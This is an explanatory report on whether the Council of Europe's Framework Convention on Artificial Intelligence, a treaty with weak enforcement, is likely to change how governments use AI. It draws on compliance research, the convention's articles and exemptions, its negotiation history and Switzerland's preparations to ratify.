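# Do framework conventions with weak enforcement change how states use AI?

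## What a framework convention is and how its effects are measured

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, drafted it and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Governments that join promise to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty has no court, inspectors or penalties, and it exempts AI used to protect national security. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about whether similar, older treaties change what governments do, and most of their arguments and methods apply to this one.

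### From signature to binding duty

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First, a minister or diplomat signs it. Signing expresses an intention to join and obliges the state not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as binding. In most countries the legislature must give its approval before ratification, which in the United States requires two thirds of the Senate. The treaty's duties apply only once the state has ratified it and it has entered into force, which normally happens after a fixed number of states have ratified. The state is then a party to the treaty and must perform it in good faith. Years can pass between signing and ratification, and some signatories never ratify.

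States can also narrow what they accept. A reservation excludes or changes the effect of a particular clause for the state that makes it. A declaration explains how a state reads a clause or plans to carry it out. International law forbids reservations that contradict a treaty's basic purpose, but if the treaty has no court, there may be nobody to give a final ruling on whether a reservation does.

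A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, which required its parties only to cooperate on research and policy, each according to its means (Chayes and Chayes, 1993, *On Compliance*). Two years later, as scientists came to agree that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans) were destroying ozone, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC consumption from its 1986 level by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. Chayes and Chayes regard starting with weak obligations as a common way to bring in many countries and tighten the rules with experience, but nothing guarantees that stricter rules will follow.

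Enforcement is weak when a treaty relies on reports and meetings of the parties, with no court, inspections or sanctions of its own. Most United Nations human rights treaties work roughly like this. *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway, 2007) describes them as binding in form but essentially unenforceable by traditional means. Governments must send reports to a UN committee, and many ignore even that duty without consequence.

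### How a treaty without sanctions could change behaviour

Trade treaties are largely self-enforcing because if one country raises its tariffs, its partners can raise theirs. Rights treaties lack this mechanism, since no government would mistreat its own citizens to punish another government for doing the same. A treaty about how a state uses AI on its own population lacks it too. Foreign governments could apply other kinds of pressure, but they rarely want to accept what they would lose by doing so. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, points to trade agreements that carry human rights conditions, which large markets mostly avoid. In 2000, the 125 countries with such conditions in their agreements had an average GDP of about $102 billion, against $469 billion for the 44 countries without them.

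Simmons therefore looks for the effects of treaties inside the countries that ratify them, and proposes three routes.

The gentlest mechanism works through the legislature's agenda. A government may favour a reform, such as a ban on child soldiers, but never get round to it. Once negotiators have produced a treaty, the government has to decide whether to ratify it, and inaction begins to look like opposition. The text also gives legislators one proposal to debate in place of several competing ones. This can change their priorities without changing their views. It requires a government that broadly agrees with the treaty and a legislature with real power to make law, and Simmons expects the results to be easier to find in statutes than in what officials do. That is a serious limit for AI, where a parliament can pass a law on automated decisions long before any agency changes how it makes them.

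Courts offer more leverage if the treaty has force in national law. In countries that lawyers call monist, ratification is enough, and the Dutch constitution even puts treaties above conflicting statutes. In dualist countries such as Britain, parliament must first pass a law that gives the treaty effect. A government can also withhold this force when it ratifies a treaty. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on freedoms such as speech and fair trial, it declared that the first 27 articles were not directly enforceable in American courts. Enforcement through courts also requires people who know their rights, lawyers to take the case, and judges whom the government does not control. Even after a successful case, the legislature may be able to reverse the result. Israel's Supreme Court ruled against certain interrogation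 methods under the UN torture convention but left the legislature free to authorise them, though doing so openly would be politically difficult. A framework convention is probably even harder to enforce this way, because a judge can do less with a general duty to take suitable measures than with a flat prohibition.

Simmons puts the most weight on campaigners. On this account people organise when the expected value of doing so is high:

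expected value of mobilising = value of success × probability of success

A ratified treaty can raise both the value people place on success and their chance of achieving it. It can lead them to see a familiar grievance as a violated right, and it improves their odds because the government has already conceded the principle in public. Opposition parties, lawyers and businesses that depend on the country's reputation abroad may join in for their own reasons. Simmons expects the largest effects on civil and political rights in countries that are partly democratic or in transition, where the product of value and probability is highest. People in a stable autocracy would gain a great deal from success, but protest is dangerous and seldom works. In a stable democracy, people can get a hearing for their demands but already have most of the rights in the treaty. A later chapter, *Mobilizing Civil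 Rights* (2023), restates the condition for these effects as people having both the motive and the means to voice their demands.

AI may not fit this pattern neatly. A stable democracy can have a gap in its protections where a technology is newer than the law. But people whom an algorithm has flagged for investigation may never find out, in which case they cannot organise against it.

Autocracies block nearly all of the ways a treaty can work through domestic politics. Their courts answer to the rulers, their legislatures approve whatever comes before them, and their campaigners risk prison. Simmons argues that a treaty may still lead people there to believe they have rights, but that fear keeps most of them from acting on that belief. The exceptions tend to come late. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the torture convention, and years later other governments used it against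 him.

Hathaway discusses some of this under domestic legal enforcement. She also describes "collateral consequences", which are reactions to a state's decision to join, or to its later conduct, that lie outside the treaty's own terms. Ratification may please rights groups at home or help a president advance a policy that the legislature would not have taken up unprompted. It may also bring foreign aid and investment, trade preferences or membership of a group of states. These rewards can encourage a state to improve its conduct, but if donors and trading partners reward ratification and largely ignore what follows, a government with a poor record can gain them by joining without improving.

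### The dispute over compliance

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally keep their treaties. They acknowledge that no one could prove this by counting, because there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the Turkish border against its invasion of Kuwait. But they find it more useful than assuming that states obey only when it benefits them. They argue that governments spend years negotiating treaties to suit their interests. Reassessing the pros and cons of every rule takes staff and time, so officials mostly follow the existing rule, and most of them also feel that they ought to.

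Chayes and Chayes usually attribute states' failure to comply with treaties to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its member states had fully reported their CFC consumption as required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, so punishing them would not have worked.

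Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this shows little about cooperation. They imagine a school board member checking whether a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that has kept its music budget, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom write ones they expect to break.

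It matters how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call its depth. They argue that deep treaties need enforcement, and illustrate this with two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff and agree to cut it. The deeper the cut, the more either side could gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement, so the threatened retaliation has to grow as well. In their example, a 5 per cent cut holds if cheating would bring two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

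Downs and colleagues are right about measurement, and *On Compliance* itself illustrates this well. Members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed the quotas its commission set, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. The case for stronger enforcement is harder to apply to human rights, since the tariff model depends on retaliation in kind. Chayes and Chayes concede that some governments have joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of obeying them, so their optimism is weakest in the field closest to the AI convention.

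Simmons also argues, against Downs and colleagues, that a government that already agrees with a treaty may act on it sooner because the treaty exists, so it is too hasty to assume the government would have done everything anyway. That is plausible, but it can only be settled by estimating what would have happened without the treaty. Compliance is behaviour that matches the treaty, whatever caused it. The treaty effect is the difference between what a state did and what it would have done had it not joined. A government can therefore comply fully without the treaty having any effect, and a treaty can greatly improve the behaviour of a government that still violates it.

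### Comparing states that join with states that stay out

Nobody can observe the same country in the same year both with and without a treaty. In *Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties*, an evidence review for the British government, Hicks (2021) lists this among the field's basic difficulties. Comparing countries that ratified with countries that did not is a flawed substitute, because the two groups already differed before ratification. States tend to join treaties that they already obey or expect never to have to obey, a problem researchers call selection.

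Hathaway found signs of both in data on more than 160 countries. Among states with clean records, the more democratic ones were more likely to ratify the torture convention. But among the most democratic states, each step up a three-level scale of torture was associated with a roughly 30 per cent lower chance of ratifying, presumably because their governments expected courts and voters to hold them to it. In the least democratic states, a bad record made no statistically significant difference to ratification. Selection can therefore make a treaty look more effective than it is if the states that join already behaved well, or less effective if they don't expect to be held to it.

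To see how the first of these errors arises and how to remove it, suppose researchers score abuses in two groups of countries before and after a treaty.

| Invented example | Abuses before | Abuses after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ratify | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| States that do not | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Gap between the groups | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Abuses fell by 10 in both groups, from 40 to 30 in the states that joined the treaty and from 60 to 50 in those that didn't, so the treaty's estimated effect is zero: (30 − 40) − (50 − 60) = 0. Comparing only the later figures could make it look as if the treaty prevented 20 abuses, but the two groups already differed by 20 at the start.

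This comparison of changes assumes that, without the treaty, abuses would have moved by the same amount in both groups. That assumption is often doubtful. Hathaway found that countries with regimes no more than ten years old were at least twice as likely as others to ratify most of the treaties studied. A country that has just overthrown a dictator may ratify a treaty and release prisoners in the same year, and the comparison would then attribute the effects of the revolution to the treaty. The method also understates the treaty's effect if countries copy its rules without joining, because their improvement narrows the difference between the groups.

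Matching is meant to make the comparison fairer by pairing each state that ratified with one that did not but had a similar record, income and political system beforehand. It cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as a new minister's determination to change things.

The findings have depended heavily on the method. Hicks describes early work by Hathaway, from 2002, in which countries that had ratified typically had better records than countries that had not. Further tests found no systematic link between ratification and better practice, and in some cases found a link with worse practice. Simmons objects that such studies looked for one uniform effect everywhere, which could hide a real improvement in some countries if there was none in the rest. Hicks notes that case studies of campaigners tend to be more encouraging but are less systematic. The data can also mislead, because monitors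 have become stricter over the years and a country that is improving can appear not to be.

### The European Convention and the Article 8 test

States often have overlapping legal duties, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a change. This is a large problem for the AI convention because a much stronger treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950, already binds every member of the Council of Europe. Under the ECHR, a person who has failed to get a remedy in the national courts can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court cannot strike down a national law, but its judgments bind the losing state, and a committee of member governments monitors whether that state complies. If a European government drops an AI system, the ECHR may well be the reason.

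Article 8, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence, is the most relevant article for surveillance and automated decisions. Once a court finds that a public authority has interfered with someone's private life, for example by collecting or storing personal data, the interference is lawful only if it passes three tests.

1. It must have a basis in law. National law has to permit the measure, and people must be able to find that law and foresee roughly how officials will use it. A vague power with no safeguards against abuse can fail here even if parliament approved it.
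2. It must pursue a legitimate aim. Article 8 lists the permitted ones, among them national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the country's economic well-being. Governments rarely lose at this stage.
3. It must be necessary in a democratic society. The measure has to answer a pressing social need and be proportionate, so that the harm to private life is not excessive for what the measure achieves. National authorities get some latitude in judging this, and judges allow them less of it when the intrusion is severe.

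In 2008 the Strasbourg court applied the tests to British police, who were keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people they had suspected but who were never convicted. The court accepted that the practice served the aim of preventing crime. It ruled against Britain on necessity because the police kept the data indefinitely, regardless of the person's age or how minor the suspected offence was.

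## What the Council of Europe's AI convention requires of governments

The AI convention requires governments to apply the rights they have already accepted in the ECHR and other human rights treaties to AI, and to have ways of preventing and remedying harm. It adds no new rights. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) has 36 articles, which the drafters explained one by one in an accompanying report (Council of Europe, 2024). The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it shows that the drafters meant to leave governments a great deal of freedom.

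The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition comes from the OECD and excludes simpler software that only follows rules people have written. A points formula that an agency's staff devised to rank benefit claimants may therefore fall outside the treaty, even if it does as much harm as a trained model. For systems within its scope, the treaty covers every stage from planning and data collection to retirement.

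### Whose AI the treaty covers

Article 3(1)(a) requires a government to apply the treaty to the AI of every public body, from ministries to town councils, and of private actors working on their behalf, including firms with public contracts. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this follows the general law of state responsibility, under which a government remains answerable for public tasks it delegates. The phrase "on their behalf" could cause disputes because lawyers disagree about which services count as public.

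The rule for all other private firms is looser. Article 3(1)(b) obliges every party to address the risks these firms' AI creates, but lets it choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and duties to firms or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which when it signs or ratifies. Stoyanova finds the two options difficult to tell apart. The explanatory report says that new legislation is not always necessary and that voluntary measures can count. A party that did nothing would break the treaty, but the minimum it must do is unclear.

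Article 3 limits the treaty's scope in three areas. A party need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests (Article 3(2)). Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 3(3)). National defence is outside the treaty (Article 3(4)). The drafters took that wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.

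Governments that use the national security exemption must still respect international law, including human rights law, and their own democratic institutions. Those obligations would bind them anyway, so the condition adds little, but it does prevent a government from citing the AI convention as permission to ignore the ECHR.

### One face-matching program, four users

Suppose a government buys software that compares a photograph with a database of faces, and gives it to a benefits office, a police force, an intelligence service and the army.

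If a benefits office uses an AI program to check that claimants are who they say they are, the treaty applies in full, even if a contractor runs the program. If the program wrongly rejects a claimant and the payments stop, the claimant should be able to learn enough about the system to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority that can deal with the complaint. The government should also have a procedure for assessing the program's risks, for instance whether it fails more often on some groups than on others.

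The convention applies when police use a face recognition database to identify a shoplifter from a shop's camera, because it covers ordinary law enforcement. It also covers police work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. If the same officers search the same database for a suspected foreign spy, the government can invoke the national security exemption. Article 33 also lets a federal country make a reservation that reflects its division of powers. The central government may then only have to encourage its regions to comply in matters they control. In the United States, where states and cities run most police forces, that could leave much police face recognition outside the convention's binding duties.

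If an intelligence service uses an AI program to track people it suspects of planning an attack, Article 3(2) frees the government from applying the treaty to that activity. The exemption depends on the activity's purpose, not on who carries it out, so it would also cover a private contractor doing the same task. By the same reasoning, the service would probably have to apply the treaty if it used the program to record its employees' working hours. A person the service wrongly identified as a suspect could still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights where it applies.

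The convention does not apply if an army uses an AI program at a wartime checkpoint, because this is national defence, though other international law still applies. Article 3(4) refers to matters of defence, not to armed forces, so it is unclear whether the convention would apply if soldiers helped the police scan a crowd at a football match.

In borderline cases the government classifies its own activity. Article 3(2) does not require it to notify anyone that it is using the national security exemption or to give reasons, and the treaty provides no court to review the decision. The line between police and intelligence work is therefore probably the weakest point in the treaty's scope. A government could reclassify a police program as intelligence work without changing its software, its database or the people involved.

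### How much the duties demand

Most of the duties tell parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose this wording so that governments could rely on laws they already had, and the explanatory report treats existing and new measures as equally sufficient. The measures need not be laws. Guidance, circulars, internal procedures and court decisions can qualify, and appropriate administrative measures may be enough wherever the treaty mentions measures. Hoxtell (2025) writes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that parties will have to transpose the treaty into law, which is more than the explanatory report requires. The study is based on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the negotiations.

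The wording also varies in strength from one article to the next.

| Article | Subject | What a party must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human rights | Have measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its existing obligations |
| 5 | Democracy and the courts | Have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine them |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Have measures to ensure "adequate" requirements, suited to the context and risk |
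| 12 | Reliability | Take measures to promote it, "as appropriate" |
| 13 | Supervised testing | Nothing strict: the text calls on parties to enable it, "as appropriate" |
| 16(4) | Bans | Assess the need for a ban or other measures on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| 26 | Oversight | Establish or designate at least one effective, independent mechanism |

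It is hard to imagine how a government could break Article 13. Article 16(4) is less strict than it sounds, because each party decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights and whether those uses call for a ban or something milder. A government that finds no such uses does not have to ban anything. The drafters also advise keeping bans for unacceptable risks and reviewing them so that governments can lift them later. In contrast, the European Union's 2024 AI Act itself prohibits certain practices.

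Article 4, the most important provision for human rights, mainly refers back to other law. The drafters did not intend the treaty to create new human rights or human rights obligations. Stoyanova compares this with a feasibility study that a Council of Europe committee published in 2020, before the negotiations. The committee considered existing rights too general to settle many questions about AI, and proposed spelling out what each right meant for people subject to AI systems. A right to a fair trial might, for example, include a right to challenge evidence obtained with an AI system. Stoyanova thinks the final text does not do this, and that the explanatory report adds confusion by describing Article 4 as a duty to reach a result. Under human rights law, a state's responsibility for harm normally depends on whether it knew of the risk and could reasonably have acted.

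Article 4 therefore mostly refers judges to rules elsewhere. But Stoyanova expects the principles on transparency, accountability and human dignity to help judges interpret those rules. The Strasbourg court regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it decides what the ECHR requires. If it also consulted the AI convention, the convention could influence binding judgments even though nobody can sue under it. That seems plausible, but the government's obligation to act would come from the ECHR.

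Unlike many human rights treaties, the convention forbids reservations, except the one for federal states. Governments have little need for reservations anyway, because the text already gives them so much discretion.

### Remedies, risk assessment and oversight

Some of the later articles are more specific and could change what an agency does. Article 14 addresses the problem that people flagged by an algorithm may never find out. Governments must ensure that relevant information about any system that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to the bodies entitled to see it. Where appropriate, the people affected must also get this information, in enough detail to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Article 14 may be the most valuable part of the treaty for the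 campaigners and lawyers on whom Simmons's account depends.

The convention's general duty to provide remedies applies only as far as a state's other international obligations already require them, and it must be consistent with domestic law. Governments may withhold information for reasons of public order or security. They also decide what counts as a "significant" effect on rights and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. An agency could argue that its software only suggests which files to open first and that an official decides every case. Under the treaty, the agency's own government would be the first to decide whether that is right, and its decision might be final.

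Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. The explanatory report mentions human review, before or after the decision, by staff with the training and authority to do it properly. Parties must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a government website. The police do not have to reveal this if that would defeat the purpose of an operation.

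Article 16 requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must continue throughout the life of a system and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also include testing the system before its first use and considering the views of people whose rights are at stake. A government may limit detailed assessments to categories of system that it has chosen in advance, and the article does not generally require it to publish them. Unpublished assessments can still improve a system, but outsiders cannot use them to put pressure on the agency responsible for it.

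The AI Act places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, and Stoyanova shows that the classification has gaps. A system for examining asylum claims can avoid this classification if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", provided it does not profile people. The convention has no such classes, so its general duties apply to every AI system within its scope that could interfere with rights. Stoyanova concludes that the lack of risk levels does not necessarily make the convention weaker. This is a fair point about Article 16, but Articles 14 and 15 bring back a threshold, which each government interprets for itself.

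Article 26 obliges each party to establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance at home. It must act independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. A government can give the task to an existing body, such as a data protection authority. According to the explanatory report, a unit inside a government department can also qualify if it is far enough removed from the people it oversees. The mechanism could therefore be a strong regulator or a small office in the ministry that buys the software. Even so, Article 26 is probably the easiest duty to check, because anyone can find out whether a government has named a body and how many staff it has. It is much harder to check whether a government has provided "adequate transparency".

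### HUDERIA, the voluntary assessment method

Article 16 does not prescribe a method for assessing risks, so the Council of Europe has published one, called HUDERIA, that governments and companies can use. The name refers to assessing risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements.

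1. A context-based risk analysis collects information about the system's purpose, design and planned use, and about the people it may affect. The assessors look for conditions that make harm more likely, such as a history of discrimination in the sector, and make a first estimate of each possible harm.
2. Through stakeholder engagement, the assessors consult people whom the system may affect, to check and correct the first analysis.
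3. The risk and impact assessment examines the possible harms in more detail.
4. The mitigation plan sets out how to prevent or reduce them, what remedies people will have, and when to review the system again.

The assessors judge each harm by its probability and its severity. Severity covers how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and for how long, and whether anyone can undo it. In the benefits office, a failed match that stops a claimant's rent money would be serious. The office could make up the lost payment later, but it could not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. The Council of Europe's summary page, *HUDERIA*, explains that the first step also screens out low-risk systems, so that their owners do not have to go through a long procedure unnecessarily.

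HUDERIA is not binding, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty. Users may change the order of the steps or adopt only some of them. A government can therefore meet Article 16 without using HUDERIA, and using it does not prove compliance. The method is also unfinished, with guidance on roles and responsibilities still to come as of the April 2026 edition. It may still be useful to governments with little experience of AI. Hoxtell reports that the Council of Europe tested it with member and observer states, and that a training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries.

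### Supervision by other governments

Each party must send a first report within two years of joining and further reports periodically, though the treaty does not set how often. The reports describe what the government has done about AI in public bodies and private firms. They do not have to cover activities the government has exempted on national security grounds, so the other parties may never learn how widely it uses the exemption.

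The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of the member governments. Reports under UN human rights treaties go to committees of independent experts, but the AI convention creates no such committee, though the conference can hold public hearings and propose ways to bring in expertise. The conference has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if the organisation's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties requests it. The conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret or apply the treaty, and according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take these into account in good faith.

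If two governments disagree about the treaty, they must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the conference can help if both agree. Article 14 guarantees individuals a way to complain to national authorities, but they cannot complain to the conference. People in Council of Europe member states can still go to the Strasbourg court, but people in Canada or Japan would have no such court.

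The closest thing to a penalty in the treaty is Article 23(8), which allows the conference to restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's principles. Breaking the AI convention would not be enough to trigger this restriction. A party can leave the convention with a little over three months' notice.

### How the negotiators weakened the text

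The negotiators began with a more demanding draft. As Stoyanova shows, the June 2022 version covered both public and private actors, and gave people rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision, and to know that they were interacting with an AI system. It divided risks into levels and provided for bans at the highest level. Before using AI in the public sector, governments would have needed a legal basis and would have had to consider whether the system was necessary and proportionate. This resembles the test that judges apply under Article 8 of the ECHR, often years after the event, but officials would have applied it before using a system.

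The next draft, in early 2023, dropped the risk levels and limited the public-sector test to systems that substantially informed decisions. By July 2023, drafters had also removed the test, most of the specific rights and the direct regulation of private firms. The public drafts do not show who wanted these changes. The Council of Europe has kept negotiating positions confidential since the 1960s, and its secretariat told Stoyanova in 2025 that they were not public.

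Hoxtell's interviews fill part of this gap, though they rely on the memories of a few anonymous participants with positions to defend. By this account, the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's member states, dominated the talks. They disagreed most about private firms, which the Commission wanted the treaty to cover unless a state opted out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted it to cover them only in states that opted in. The Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies, but Congress had passed no general law on AI companies, and American negotiators insisted that they could not sign a treaty that covered firms by default. The American model largely prevailed, but the Commission secured the declaration in which each state must explain what it will do about private firms.

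On national security, it was American officials who wanted broader coverage, partly because they thought states that respect human rights should not make exceptions for security. An interviewee from a civil society organisation said the Americans also hoped to keep out governments such as China's, which would not accept such limits. The EU's member states had already insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, because EU law leaves it to them, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans eventually accepted the EU's position.

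Both sides therefore defended the limits of their own domestic law. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that governments seldom write treaties they expect to break. According to Hoxtell, EU officials knew throughout that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention, so the treaty may require little of the EU's 27 members beyond what they would have done anyway. Countries without an AI law have more to change, but they too can point to existing measures.

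The Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, also preferred a treaty that many countries would join to a more demanding one. Civil society groups opposed this, and Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned that without enforceable rights the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. They called for independent oversight, outright bans on some uses, and for the treaty to cover early research. AlgorithmWatch objected to exempting technology companies and security authorities. Governments kept these groups out of the drafting sessions, officially to speed up the talks and prevent leaks, but the groups could comment on drafts. Hoxtell credits them with the impact assessments in Article 16 and the condition that exempted security activities must respect human rights law.

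Company representatives realised early that the treaty would probably place no new duties directly on companies, and their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

### The case for starting with a flexible treaty

Defenders of the convention reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. The 2020 feasibility study recommended a framework convention for this reason, and added that detailed rules might be premature and could obstruct innovation. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but leave states room to fit them to their own legal systems. Hoxtell also points to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which countries far beyond Europe have adopted and which has stayed relevant for decades because it rests on general principles rather than particular technologies.

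On this view, governments can tighten the rules later, as they did with the rules protecting the ozone layer. If a state chooses softer measures for private firms, the drafters expect it to develop those measures over time. The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues.

The treaty can be amended, but a single government can block a change, because amendments need approval from the Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party. The drafters meant this procedure mainly for minor changes and thought major ones could take the form of protocols. A protocol on police face recognition, for example, would be a separate treaty that bound only the states that ratified it. Parties can amend their declarations on private firms at any time, but the text doesn't prevent them from choosing a weaker approach.

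Negotiators made their largest concession on private firms to keep the United States in, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify the treaty. If it does not ratify, the other parties will have accepted a weaker text without gaining the member they wanted most. The concession may still have helped attract Canada, Japan and Britain, which supported the American position.

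The parties must adopt rules of procedure for their conference within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, which gives them their first chance to make the treaty more demanding. The rules will determine the format of national reports and how the parties handle them. The treaty leaves these rules open, so the first governments to ratify could require detailed reports, publish them and let outside groups comment. But they must agree by consensus, and Hoxtell notes that close scrutiny might discourage other states from joining.

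## What signatories have done since 2024

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not yet bind any government. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the convention, and only the European Union had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

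The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. If four more governments had ratified in December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027, and their first reports would have been due by April 2029. Any effect of the treaty so far can therefore only come from governments preparing to join.

### Who has signed, and who is left to ratify

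The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

This ratification does not include the EU's 27 member states. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), only the EU itself joins, because the treaty covers much the same ground as the EU's AI Act. All 27 states belong to the Council of Europe, so the three ratifications required from its members have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

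| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| European Union | The EU, on behalf of its 27 members (ratified) |
| European Economic Area, outside the EU | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway |
| Candidates for EU membership | Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Ukraine |
| Other Council of Europe members | Andorra, Armenia, San Marino, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Outside the Council of Europe | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |

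Ten of the fifteen have a reason to regulate AI apart from the convention. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area, and the seven candidates must bring their laws into line with the EU's before joining. If Montenegro passes an AI law in 2028, it will be very hard to tell whether the convention or the prospect of EU membership was responsible. Switzerland and Britain are more informative cases because neither is obliged to copy the AI Act.

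### The gaps Switzerland found in its own law

Switzerland is the clearest candidate for a treaty effect. Its government, the Federal Council, decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the treaty and signed it the following month. Before the decision, the Federal Office of Justice had compared Swiss federal law with the treaty, and the Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) gives the results.

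| State of Swiss law | Treaty provisions |
|---|---|
| Appears sufficient | Democracy and the courts (Article 5), public consultation (19) |
| Has rules, but they do not go far enough | Transparency and oversight (8), safe innovation (13), remedies (14), procedural safeguards (15) |
| Has no corresponding general rules | Risk and impact management (16), oversight mechanisms (26) |

Switzerland, a rich democracy with independent courts, concluded that it would have to change its law to comply with at least six of the treaty's articles. This counts against the view that the treaty only restates what its members already do. The treaty has some depth for Switzerland, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

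The Swiss government's own lawyers did the reading, however, and they read the text fairly strictly. They counted Article 13 among the gaps, for instance, which is odd because it only calls on parties to enable supervised testing. They also concluded that self-regulation by companies would not be enough unless the government took measures too. Another country could read the same articles and decide that its existing guidance was adequate, and no court would correct it.

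Swiss law already requires companies and federal bodies to assess any processing of personal data that creates a high risk to people's fundamental rights. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a set of briefing papers for a workshop on the bill, gives two reasons why this falls short of the risk assessment required by Article 16. First, an AI system can do harm without processing personal data. For example, a program could decide which neighbourhoods to patrol from area statistics alone. Second, the data protection law covers privacy and closely related rights but does not directly cover others, such as protection from discrimination, especially in the private sector.

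Enforcement of the existing duty is also fairly weak. An organisation that skips the assessment faces no direct penalty. The data protection commissioner can order an assessment, under threat of a fine of up to 250,000 francs, and can stop the processing, but only after learning of the case. Companies that have consulted their own data protection adviser need not consult the commissioner even when a high risk remains, so private companies very rarely do.

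Switzerland's Office of Justice is sceptical about banning particular uses of AI in the public sector. The Swiss constitution already forbids the state to interfere with fundamental rights without a legal basis, or to violate their core. The office argues that a ban in ordinary law would be largely symbolic, because parliament could lift it at any time. It suggests that the law could instead require parliament to specifically authorise some uses of AI. This would restore, for Switzerland alone, part of the legal-basis test that negotiators removed from the treaty in 2023.

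### A bill that is still being drafted

The Swiss government is drafting a bill with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to the Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wants most of the changes to be sector-specific, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights.

Switzerland's progress has been slow. The government had planned to open a public consultation by the end of 2026, the date also given in the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, but by October 2026 it had moved the consultation to spring 2027. It must then revise the bill and take it through parliament, and opponents may be able to force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. The law seems unlikely to take effect before 2029.

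In the meantime, the Swiss government is promoting voluntary measures. At a meeting described in its *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants from politics, business, universities and civil society broadly supported this approach because legislation usually takes several years. The Office of Communications has since published a survey of federal agencies' work in sectors such as health and transport, and a toolkit that helps companies and trade associations write codes of conduct. Neither the survey nor the toolkit requires public bodies to change how they use AI.

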